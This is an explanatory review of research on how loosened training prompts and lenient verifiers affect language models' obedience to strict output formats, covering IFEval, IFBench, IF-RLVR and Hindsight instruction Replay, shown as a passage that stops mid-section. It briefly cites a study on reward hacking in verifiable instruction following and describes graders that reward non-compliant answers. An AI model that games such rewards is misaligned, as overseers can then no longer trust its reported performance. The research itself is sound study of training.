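# How loosening training prompts affects obedience to strict output formats

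## What is a strict format, and in what ways can a training prompt be looser?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt from a user or another program, it produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many prompts combine a task, such as summarising a report, with format constraints, which are requirements for the answer's form, such as its length or layout. Developers train models on large collections of prompts, and these often have looser format constraints than deployment prompts, the ones the model receives in use. A small, scattered body of research is relevant to how this difference affects a model's ability to follow exact formats.

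### Task and format

The prompt "Give the advantages of cycling to work, in exactly five bullets, each under 12 words, no other text" combines a task, giving the advantages, with three format constraints: a count, a length limit and a ban on anything outside the list. Researchers separate tasks from constraints in much the same way. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, write *t* for the task and *c* for the constraints on the output. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, also distinguish "hard" constraints, which code can check, from "soft" ones such as style, which need a judgement about meaning.

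An answer can do well on the task and badly on the format, or the reverse, and sometimes the two conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that must not use any word twice, a rule that a good recipe will probably break.

A format is strict when an answer either meets it exactly or fails. Formats are usually strict because a program reads the output. Software that expects JSON, a plain-text notation for data, may stop working if the answer opens with a friendly sentence. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, scores answers both on partial compliance and as pass or fail. An answer of 48 words against a target of 50 earns about 0.96 for partial compliance but still counts as a fail. Similarly, a person would hardly notice six bullets instead of five, but a script that fills five boxes on a slide would break.

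### How training uses a prompt

Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text, then train it further on prompts. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete open recipe for this later phase, with three kinds of training in sequence: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a more recent open model family, describes the same order. Each kind of training uses the prompt differently.

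SFT trains a model on prompts paired with answers, making each token of the answer more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. The prompt serves only as context. A chapter published by Manning describes the usual method, prompt masking, which trains the model to predict answers but not users' messages. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the answer obeys the prompt. If the cycling prompt comes with a six-bullet answer, SFT makes six bullets more likely. The result therefore depends on how carefully someone assembled the pairs. For this stage, Lambert and colleagues prepared 29,980 pairs whose prompts contain checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs.

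DPO, the most common form of preference training in this literature, needs two answers to each prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The constraints in the prompt matter only through the choice between the two answers. Pyatkin and colleagues built such pairs by sampling answers from five models and running a check for each constraint. The chosen answer met every constraint and the rejected answer failed at least one. For the cycling prompt, a list of five might be chosen over a list of six. If an annotator had instead chosen the livelier list, the model could learn nothing about counting from the pair, or learn the wrong thing.

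In RLVR, the model learns from its own answers instead of given ones. It writes several answers to each prompt (16 in most of Pyatkin and colleagues' runs), a verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting what data a model trained on, describes the verifier as a fixed set of rules that replaces the learned reward model in older methods. RLVR on format constraints is called IF-RLVR. Here the developer writes the prompt and the verifier separately, so they may not match. For example, the prompt can require exactly five bullets while the code accepts anything from four to six.

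When a prompt has several constraints, the developer must also decide how to combine the checks into a reward. Zhang and colleagues describe the trade-off. An all-or-nothing reward is often zero for a weak model, which then has little to learn from. An average over the constraints is above zero more often but makes the reason for failure less clear. For example, six short bullets with no other text score two thirds, and so do five short bullets under an unwanted heading.

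### How obedience is scored

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard benchmark, which was designed to be scored entirely by a program. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. Some concern layout, such as writing the whole output in JSON or using exactly N bullet points. Others ban commas, fix the closing phrase or require lowercase throughout. Limits on word and sentence counts are always given as "at least", "around" or "at most" some number, so a high IFEval score is weak evidence that a model can hit an exact word count.

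IFEval scores answers in two ways, strict and loose. Strict scoring checks the answer as the model wrote it. Loose scoring checks the original answer and seven edited versions, which cover every combination of three edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line, and the last line. The constraint counts as met if any of the eight versions passes. Zhou and colleagues added loose scoring because strict checks sometimes reject answers that a person would accept, such as one that ends with the required phrase but puts it in bold.

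The leniency of loose scoring matters a good deal for strict formats. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes correct JSON that follows the line "Sure, here is the answer:", which passes loose scoring but fails strict scoring. The same would happen to the cycling list if it came after such a line. Zhou and colleagues also warn that loose scoring can wrongly pass an overlong answer, because removing a line may bring it under its word limit. The gap in their results was modest. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring, while the smaller PaLM 2 S went from 43.1% to 47.0%. The strict figure is the relevant one when a program reads the output.

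There are also two ways to count. Let *s* be 1 for a constraint that the answer meets and 0 for one that it fails. For a prompt with *n* constraints, Zhang and colleagues define:

- instruction-level accuracy = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ
- constraint-level accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The product is 1 only if the answer meets every constraint, while the mean gives credit for each constraint separately. Six short bullets with no other text score 0 on instruction-level accuracy (the product) and 0.67 on constraint-level accuracy (the mean). Papers name these measures differently, which causes confusion. Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an "instruction", so their "prompt-level" accuracy is the product and their "inst-level" accuracy counts constraints separately. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) explicitly translates the terms the same way.

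The gap between the two measures grows quickly as constraints are added. Suppose a prompt has five constraints, the model meets each one 95% of the time, and the failures are independent. Constraint-level accuracy is then 95%, but the chance of meeting all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Independence is a fair approximation, since Vasileva tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints and found only weak correlations between failures (mean coefficient 0.067). The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to sentences. Over the whole test, GPT-5.5 met 79.8% of individual constraints and satisfied 64.2% of prompts in full. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 46.4% and 12.4%.

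An "IFEval score" is therefore ambiguous unless the standard and level are given. Lambert and colleagues report the loose prompt-level figure, while *IFEval* in Inspect Evals, the UK government's evaluation code, averages all four combinations of standard and level. For GPT-4 in 2023, that average would be 81.3%, more than four points above the strict prompt-level figure for the same answers. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, avoids this ambiguity by using both standards at both levels. IFEval has also become easy. Pyatkin and colleagues note that models as small as two billion parameters score above 80%, and they built IFBench, with 58 further kinds of constraint, to test whether instruction-following transfers beyond IFEval.

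### Five ways to loosen a prompt

A loosened prompt is a training prompt that demands less or permits more than the deployment prompt. Suppose the deployment prompt is the cycling prompt, with all three of its constraints. A developer could loosen the training prompt in any of the following ways.

| Way of loosening | Format part of the training prompt | An answer that training could reinforce |
|---|---|---|
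| Deletion | "exactly five bullets, each under 12 words" | An opening sentence, then five short bullets |
| Widening | "three to eight bullets, each under 30 words, no other text" | Six bullets of about 20 words |
| Refitting | "bullets, each under 12 words, no other text", rewritten after the model produced six bullets | The same six bullets |
| Contradiction | "a short introduction, then exactly five bullets, each under 12 words" | Five short bullets and no introduction |
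| Lenient grading | The deployment wording, unchanged | "Sure, here they are:", then five short bullets |

A developer can delete or widen a constraint by looking only at the prompt, before seeing any answer. Deletion removes all mention of the constraint, while widening keeps it but makes it easier to satisfy. Pyatkin and colleagues did something close to widening when they trained on numerical ranges that differed from the test ranges. In one condition, the training prompts set maximums of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts set maximums of 1 to 20, so the model practised almost entirely on the looser limits.

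Refitting rewrites a prompt to fit an answer the model has already given. In Zhang and colleagues' method, Hindsight instruction Replay, the model first answers a prompt with several constraints. For some of the failed answers, the method shortens the prompt by deleting the constraints the answer missed, then rewards the answer as a success under the shortened prompt. The original prompt also stays in training, with the same answer still marked as a failure. A different rewrite could change a required number from "five" to "six", which would leave the prompt just as exact.

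Contradiction adds to the prompt either a request for something the answer leaves out, as in the table, or permission to include it ("you may begin with an introduction"). Inoculation prompting also adds a request, but for an unwanted trait that the training answers do have.

Lenient grading relaxes the check without changing the prompt. A developer who used IFEval's loose scoring as an RLVR reward would reward an answer containing the line "Sure, here they are:" despite the ban on other text. A judging model can also be lenient without anyone intending it. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o as a judge with rule-based checks on prompts containing five constraints. The judge passed 81.5% of answers as fully compliant, while the rules passed 57.4%. The paper was comparing evaluation methods, but a judge with the same bias would reward many failures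 if used in training. SFT has no reward to relax, so the lenience occurs earlier, when someone selects which answers to keep.

### Matched and mismatched prompts

Training prompts also differ in whether their paired answers obey them, which the table doesn't show and which may matter more than the amount of loosening. A training prompt is matched if its paired answer meets every demand in it, and mismatched otherwise. The table's examples of deletion, widening and refitting are all matched, because the answers obey their training prompts even though they would fail the deployment prompt. The examples of contradiction and lenient grading are mismatched, because the contradiction answer lacks the required introduction and the lenient grading answer contains text that its prompt forbids. An unused permission is a borderline case. If the prompt says "you may begin with an introduction", an answer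 without one breaks no rule, so the pair counts as matched, but training repeatedly shows the model that the permission makes no difference.

One hypothesis is that matched prompts are fairly harmless, because the answer still follows the prompt and the model loses only some practice with tight limits. A mismatched prompt would do more damage, because it teaches the model that it can ignore format instructions. Both claims are open to doubt. If every answer to a prompt with no format constraint happens to be a five-bullet list, each pair is matched, but the model may still learn to write five bullets whatever the prompt. A mismatch might also weaken the model's obedience to only one phrase. The cleanest experiment would keep the answers fixed and change only the prompts, because when looser prompts also bring sloppier answers, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

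Training can lead a model to over-generalise or under-generalise. A model that over-generalises applies a trained format to prompts that don't require it or that specify another. For example, after much practice on the cycling prompt, it may answer a request to explain inflation in one paragraph with five bullets. A model that under-generalises obeys a constraint only in the forms, ranges or wordings used in training. It may keep to "under 12 words" but exceed the same limit when it is worded "eleven words at most". IFEval is better suited to catching under-generalising, because its verifiers check only the constraints in each prompt. If a prompt's only constraint is a ban on commas, an answer in five needless bullets would pass as long as it had no commas.

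## Does training on some format constraints carry over to constraints never trained?

No training set can include every format constraint that users will later ask for. A model trained on bullet counts and word limits will eventually be asked for a CSV file (a plain-text table) with exactly seven rows, or for an emoji at the end of every sentence. All its training prompts were loose about these constraints, because none of them mentioned them. Transfer experiments measure how well a model follows such untrained constraints. They are only indirect evidence about loosening, since they compare trained constraints with untrained ones rather than strict training prompts with looser versions of the same prompts.

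### The gap between IFEval and IFBench

By 2025, a model with a high IFEval score might be good at following constraints in general, or only at following the benchmark's 25 types. Developers knew these types, and some generated training data from them. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which describes combining synthetic instructions with IFEval's constraints.

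Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFBench to tell the difference. Its 58 constraints fall into seven groups: counts, ratios, words, sentences, formats, copying, and a custom group of self-contained tasks, such as listing the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order. Language model users suggested some constraints they had tried, and the researchers wrote others to cover core skills. A Python function checks compliance with each constraint. The researchers attached the constraints outside the custom group to real, unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Annotators then confirmed that each of the 300 prompts made sense as a whole. A separate set of 29 constraints, called IFTrain, is for training.

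Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu-3-8B-DPO, which was trained with SFT and then DPO, scored 81.1 on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. They may well be right, but the gap alone is weak evidence because IFBench is also harder. They looked for challenging constraints, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so a model trained on neither benchmark would probably also do worse on IFBench. Training experiments give better evidence because they test the same model on the same prompts before and after training.

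### The IF-RLVR recipe

To build a training prompt, Pyatkin and colleagues took a request from Tülu 3's SFT data and appended one or more constraints from IFTrain, from IFEval, or from both, with wider numerical ranges for the IFEval ones. A list of conflicts kept out impossible combinations (all capitals and all lowercase, for instance). Most experiments used about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The reward for an answer to a prompt with *n* constraints was:

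reward = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

Here vᵢ is the verifier's result for constraint *i*, mᵢ is a multiplier and wᵢ is a weight. The multipliers and weights let a developer make some constraints count for more than others. If they all equal 1, and the verifier returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is the number of constraints met. On the cycling prompt, a response with five short bullets and no other text gets a reward of 3, and one with six short bullets and no other text gets 2.

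The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for the model's answers to the same prompt, and less probable if it is below. The six-bullet answer therefore becomes more probable whenever most of the other answers do worse, even though a strict check would fail it. Of two later studies, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses the average over constraints, which keeps the partial credit, while *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward only when every constraint passes.

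### How much carried over

IF-RLVR raised Tülu-3-8B-DPO from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The IFEval gain mostly reflects practice, since the training data included IFEval's own constraint types. The 19-point IFBench gain measures transfer. These figures come from the paper's tables, but its text reports a rise from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The starting values in the text match the finished Tülu 3 model, which had already been through RLVR.

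The gains were uneven across groups of constraints:

| Group of constraints | Benchmark | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | IFEval | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Detectable format | IFEval | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Keywords | IFEval | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Length | IFEval | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| Count | IFBench | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | IFBench | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Words | IFBench | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentence | IFBench | 13.3 | 36.7 |

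Obedience to untrained layout rules, such as a fixed template or nested bullets, rose by 29 points. Obedience to untrained counting rules rose by only 8, although many of them set a minimum rather than an exact number. Even after training, the model failed more than a third of the untrained format constraints, which would be too many for software that needs every answer to follow the required format.

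Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 95,373 training prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues released. They trained five model configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, and Tülu-3-8B-DPO. The average IFBench score rose from 26.98 to 44.93, close to the original result, but answer quality fell in every configuration. The transfer to IFBench therefore occurs in more than one model and has been found by more than one laboratory.

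It is less clear how far the constraints had to travel. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the test constraints as unseen, but Wei and colleagues print all the constraint types in full, and some in the training and test sets are nearly the same:

| IFTrain, for training | IFBench, for testing |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword at word *m* of sentence *n* | Put a keyword at word *m* of sentence *n* |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
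| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Never start adjacent words with consecutive letters | Never start adjacent words with the same letter |
| Include a palindrome | Include ten palindromes of five or more letters |

These five pairs cover under a tenth of IFBench's constraint types. If each type appears about equally often, they can't account for the whole 19-point gain, even if the model went from failing them all to passing them all. Other IFBench constraints resemble trained ones more loosely, and results by group don't show how much each resemblance contributed. Some constraints, such as indenting each line further than the last, don't obviously resemble anything in IFTrain. The constraints counted as "never trained" therefore range from reworded versions of trained ones to new kinds of task.

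### Which choices in the training data mattered

Pyatkin and colleagues first varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. A maximum of five or six gave better results on both benchmarks than a maximum of three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. This is the opposite of loosening, since the training prompts could contain more constraints than the test prompts. But a prompt with more constraints also gives more practice, so the benefit may come from the extra practice as much as from the difficulty of meeting several constraints at once.

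In another set of runs, Pyatkin and colleagues kept all 29 IFTrain constraints and added 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of the IFEval types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number added. The researchers still conclude that a larger and more varied set of constraints helps generalisation, but in this experiment nearly doubling the number of types did little for constraints outside both sets.

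They also removed one category of IFEval constraints from training at a time. Leaving out length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter case or detectable format, the category that includes JSON and bullet counts, made hardly any difference, and the model still reached 89.65. But these two categories had the least room to improve. Before any of this training, Tülu-3-8B-DPO already scored 94.2 on detectable format and 82.9 on letter case, compared with 79.3 on keywords and 68.6 on length. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that practice on other constraints teaches a model to follow JSON and bullet rules. These results also cover only IFEval, so they don't show whether practice with layout rules helps a model follow new ones.

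GRPO was clearly better than DPO at teaching the trained constraints, which IFEval tests, but most of that advantage did not carry over to the untrained constraints in IFBench. Both methods used the same 31,751 prompts. Starting from Tülu-3-8B-DPO, GRPO scored 10 points higher than further DPO on IFEval (89.65 vs. 79.67) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 vs. 29.3). Starting from the earlier SFT model, GRPO led by 8.9 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench.

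The choice of prompts may explain why even GRPO scored so far below the main run's 44.6 here. Each DPO pair needed one fully correct answer, so the set left out every prompt that all five sampled models had failed. Of the fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% to prompts with five. The filter removed most of the hard cases, and any method that selects training prompts by whether a model already succeeds on them risks doing the same.

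Reasoning before answering seemed to help with transfer. Pyatkin and colleagues trained some models directly from their pre-trained base versions, using a template that prompts for reasoning first. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way scored 54.1 on IFBench, almost ten points above Tülu-3-8B-DPO after IF-RLVR, although it scored four points lower on IFEval. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, scoring 53.7 when trained from the base model and 45.9 when trained from the instruction-tuned one. These runs changed the starting model, the template and the output limit (10,240 tokens instead of 2,048), so the separate effect of reasoning is uncertain.

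### Transfer from and to other kinds of constraint

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained on fewer and broader constraint types. Their data set has about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each, covering length, keywords, format, content and style. Code checks the first three types, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges content and style. For the SFT version of Tülu 3, strict prompt-level accuracy on IFEval rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. Scores improved in every IFEval category except the language of the answer, where the model already had a perfect score, and rules about how an answer starts and ends. Gains were larger for the types in the training data.

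The five types include length, keywords and format, which together cover much of IFEval. Categories such as letter case and punctuation are therefore a better test of transfer, provided that the training data's format constraints did not include them. One ablation gives stronger evidence. Peng and colleagues removed the code checks and rewarded only the constraints that the model judged, so meeting length, format and keyword constraints brought no reward. The IFEval score still reached 76.2%, nearly eight points above the starting score and slightly higher than the 74.7% from code checks alone. Rewarding obedience to content and style constraints apparently made the model more obedient to checkable formats as well. Training with code checks alone had fewer constraints to reward, since the model judged about 78% of those in the data. Using both gave the best result.

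Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *LIFT*. Their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, asks for a document on a given topic and usually attaches constraints to particular sections, such as a word that must appear three times in one section and not elsewhere. It also scores whether each section contains the requested content. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either IFTrain or their own data set, LIFT-Train. IFTrain added 16.0 points on IFBench and 5.2 on IFEval, but only 2.8 on LIFT-Bench. LIFT-Train added 39.9 points on LIFT-Bench, but only 0.8 on IFBench and 1.1 on IFEval. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, two benchmarks related to neither training set, IFTrain lowered scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, while LIFT-Train raised them by 0.9 and 0.3.

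Each data set thus helped mainly with constraints resembling its own. Goldstein and colleagues accordingly treat IFBench as in-distribution for IFTrain. Pyatkin and colleagues call it out-of-domain, but the results fit the in-distribution label better. However, the median answer to validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 during training on IFTrain, and such short answers would do badly on any benchmark that also scores content. Poor results on LIFT-Bench may therefore partly reflect missing content rather than a failure to obey unfamiliar constraints.

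Yoon and colleagues' results help separate these two explanations. They tested their IF-RLVR models on three benchmarks that use rubrics (lists of criteria) and found an improvement over the starting model in only 14 of 45 comparisons. On one of the three, ComplexBench, the format score rose in four of the five configurations, by about five points for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, but the scores for lexical, semantic and usefulness criteria fell in all five. Format training therefore helped with format demands outside its own family of benchmarks, but the benefit was modest and did not extend to other kinds of demand.

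Scores on format benchmarks can improve without any format training. Wei and colleagues trained two models by RLVR on mathematics alone, with a reward for correct final answers. Average success rose by 3.2 percentage points on IFBench and 6.5 on IFEval for Qwen3-8B-Base, and by 1.6 and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both models started without instruction training, so learning to give a proper answer may account for much of the gain. However, the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers passed fell, by 9.8 points on IFEval for Qwen3-8B-Base. The models became more consistent on prompts they could already manage but lost their occasional successes on others. Wei and colleagues ran each configuration once, so small differences deserve caution, but a gain of two or three points on IFBench does not by itself show that a model has learnt anything about formats.

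### Coverage and data selection

If transfer is mostly to similar constraints, a training set needs to cover many kinds of constraints. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, offer some indirect support. Using two models and two general instruction data sets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM, they compared SFT on a full data set with SFT on the best 10% of it, as chosen by each of five selection methods. On most tests of knowledge and answer quality, the selected 10% matched or beat the full set.

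On IFEval, however, training on the full data set gave the highest score in all four combinations of model and data. With Alpaca-GPT4, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.83 when trained on the full set and 42.37 when trained on the best selection. Mistral 7B scored 41.74 and 38.35. Han and Huang suggest that instruction following depends more on coverage and scale, and less on the quality of individual examples, than other abilities do.

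The experiment doesn't show whether coverage or scale matters. A model trained on a tenth of the data saw fewer kinds of instruction, but it also took a tenth of the training steps, because every model went through its data three times. Neither data set focuses on format constraints, and the selection methods were not designed to preserve them. Still, a developer who prunes training data and then checks only answer quality could weaken obedience to formats without noticing.

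### What the rise in IFBench scores means

By late November 2026, the top three models on IFBench scored more than 30 points higher than GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet had in mid-2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 (Medium) first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

One likely cause is training on similar constraints. IFTrain, its verifiers and its training prompts are public, and reinforcement learning on checkable constraints is now a normal stage of development. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pre-training, includes such a stage and uses IFBench to measure the result. Its 14,000 synthetic prompts each combine two to six constraints, such as length, structure and keywords. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning that included the same kind of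 task, and the later model in every pair met more IFBench constraints. IFBench's own 58 constraints are also public, so a developer could train on them directly, although none of these studies shows that anyone has.

Reasoning is another likely cause. A model that drafts an answer, counts the words and corrects the draft can satisfy a constraint it was never trained on. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ComplexIF* that turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on their benchmark from 22.3% to 37.6%, with no further training. Improvement from reasoning would be more valuable than familiarity with particular constraints, because it should extend to any format a user specifies.

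ComplexIF also gives reason to doubt that models have mastered IFBench's constraints. Its checkable part reuses 54 of the 58 constraints, placing one to three of them in a conversation of four to ten user turns. Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight attempts, so every task was possible. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the constraints in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Satisfying several constraints at once was a major difficulty, but models often failed single constraints too. The comparison with the leaderboard is rough, because ComplexIF tested different models, balanced the mix of constraint types and ran most of the open models without reasoning. Still, a high score on IFBench does not guarantee that a model will obey the same constraints in other settings.

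Outsiders can't tell how much each of these causes contributed to the leading commercial models' improvement, because the training data are private. In the open experiments, small models trained on IFTrain mostly scored between about 41% and 54% on IFBench, whatever their starting point, and the highest of those scores came from models that reasoned first. Reaching 83% must take something more than that recipe on small models, whether larger models, longer reasoning or training constraints closer to the test.

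## What happens when a constraint is dropped from the training prompt?

The transfer experiments compared constraints that models had been trained on with constraints they had not. A more direct way to study loosening is to delete a constraint from a training prompt and keep everything else. Developers usually do this to help a weak model, which rarely earns an all-or-nothing reward when the list of constraints is long. But training on shortened prompts may weaken obedience to full ones. In most of the methods here, the answer still fits the shortened prompt, so prompt and answer are matched.

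### How Hindsight instruction Replay works

Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), the method of Zhang and colleagues, deletes only the constraints that an answer has already failed. Their training set, HIR-16K, has about 17,000 prompts with at least five constraints each. Each prompt goes through four steps:

1. The model writes six answers. Code checks the hard constraints and a judging model, DeepSeek-V3.1, checks the soft ones. The reward is all-or-nothing.
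2. The method selects two of the failed answers.
3. It shortens the prompt to fit each selected answer, which then earns a reward of 1.
4. The model trains on all eight pairs: six with the full prompt and two with a shortened one.

Full prompts therefore make up three quarters of the training pairs.

The selection in step 2 depends on a score:

score = diversity + λ × integrity

Diversity is the entropy of the model's predictions, summed over the answer's tokens. It is high when the model spread probability over many plausible next tokens. Integrity is the share of constraints that the answer met. Its weight, λ, starts at 2 and grows by 5% with each training step, so it is 2 × 1.05ˢ after *s* steps. Suppose one failed answer met six of eight constraints and another met four. The difference in integrity is 0.25, which adds 0.5 to the better answer's score at the start, about 6 after 50 steps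 and about 66 after 100.

Early in training, HiR mostly replays varied answers, even if they missed many constraints. Later it shifts toward answers that missed only a few. Fewer constraints are then dropped from each prompt, so the shortened prompts should become stricter as training goes on.

### What partial credit hides

The usual remedy for all-zero rewards is partial credit, the average over constraints. Three failed answers to the cycling prompt show how HiR differs from it:

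| Answer | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit | Constraints left after rewriting | Reward after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six short bullets, nothing else | 0 | 2/3 | Under 12 words per bullet; no other text | 1 |
| An opening sentence, then five short bullets | 0 | 2/3 | Exactly five bullets; under 12 words per bullet | 1 |
| Five bullets, one of them 20 words long, nothing else | 0 | 2/3 | Exactly five bullets; no other text | 1 |

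The three answers get the same partial credit, whereas HiR pairs each one with a prompt that lists only what it got right.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how partial credit can also push a model the wrong way in preference training. For example, a prompt might set six constraints, A to F. One answer meets A, B, C and D, and another meets D, E and F. Training favours the first because it meets more constraints, although only the second meets E and F. The model may then learn to break E and F.

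Huang and colleagues reverse a failed constraint instead of deleting it. If an answer exceeds a limit of "fewer than 200 words", they rewrite the prompt to require at least 200. With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average score on SysBench, a test of obedience to standing instructions over several turns, from 62.5 with ordinary DPO to 67.1. On Multi-IF, a three-turn extension of IFEval, the score rose from 66.7 to 69.2. The method also requires a larger preference gap when two answers differ on more constraints, so reversal may not account for the whole gain. Reversal can also make a prompt much looser, since the opposite of "exactly five bullets" is any other number of bullets.

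Partial credit has often worked better than all-or-nothing rewards. It gave higher scores on IFEval and IFBench for all three models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on HIR-16K in *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*. For the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, partial credit gave higher scores on all seven benchmarks, including 49.0 against 36.0 on MulDimIF. For Qwen3-4B, the seven-benchmark averages were almost equal, at 62.4 with partial credit and 62.8 without. Getting no reward seems to be a bigger problem for a weak model than getting an ambiguous one.

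### One answer under two prompts

HiR does more than provide extra successes, because the replayed answer also stays in training as a failure under the full prompt. Zhang and colleagues show that the training objective amounts to a preference on two levels. In simplified form, training increases:

α₁π(yʷ | q) − β₁π(yˡ | q) + α₂π(yʳ | q′) − β₂π(yʳ | q)

Here π(y | q) is the probability the model gives answer y after prompt q, averaged over the answer's tokens. The full prompt is q and the shortened one is q′. The answer yʷ succeeded under the full prompt, yˡ failed, and yʳ failed but was later replayed. The coefficients α and β are positive and depend on the rewards.

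The first two terms are ordinary preference learning, while the last two compare prompts instead of answers. In the cycling example, the six-bullet list becomes more probable when the prompt sets no count and less probable when it says "exactly five bullets". The two prompts differ only in the count, so the model gets a clear signal that the count matters. The derivation ignores clipping, a safeguard that limits the size of each update, and treats every token of an answer as equally good or bad, so it describes the general direction of training rather than each step.

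Without the penalty under the full prompt, the model would learn that six bullets are acceptable when nobody specifies a number, but not what to do when somebody asks for five.

### What HiR achieved

Zhang and colleagues compared HiR with reinforcement learning on the same data under each of the two rewards. They report instruction-level accuracy. They also ran a version of HiR that chose answers for replay at random.

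| Model and benchmark | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit | Random replay | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFBench | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
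| Qwen3-4B, IFBench | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

HiR scored highest among the training methods in 20 of 21 cases across seven instruction-following benchmarks and three models. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on FollowBench, where DPO did better. HIR-16K draws partly on IFTrain, so the IFBench gains include transfer between similar constraints.

Random replay helps separate the effect of shortened prompts from the effect of choosing answers well. The fairest baseline is the one with the same all-or-nothing reward as HiR. Random replay beat that baseline by 0.2 to 4.7 points in the six rows, and careful selection added another 1.1 to 3.7. Compared with partial credit, random replay ranged from 0.6 points worse to 2.2 points better. Much of HiR's advantage over partial credit therefore comes from the choice of answers, especially for Llama-3.2-3B on IFEval.

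The baselines also vary between laboratories. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same data, it scored 32.5 on IFBench with the all-or-nothing reward and 32.9 with partial credit, compared with 34.1 and 36.9 in Zhang and colleagues' runs. The 4-point gap between the two partial-credit scores is about as large as HiR's lead over partial credit. Zheng and colleagues did not run HiR itself, so its gains still need an independent check.

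The main limitation of the HiR results as evidence about loosening is that every run kept the full prompts. Zhang and colleagues showed that matched, shortened prompts help when added to strict ones, but they did not test replacing the strict prompts with the shortened ones.

### When most of the prompts are shortened

Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing replacement. They used on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes an answer and a fixed "teacher" model scores each token. The student's reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's. The teachers had already trained on HIR-16K with an all-or-nothing reward.

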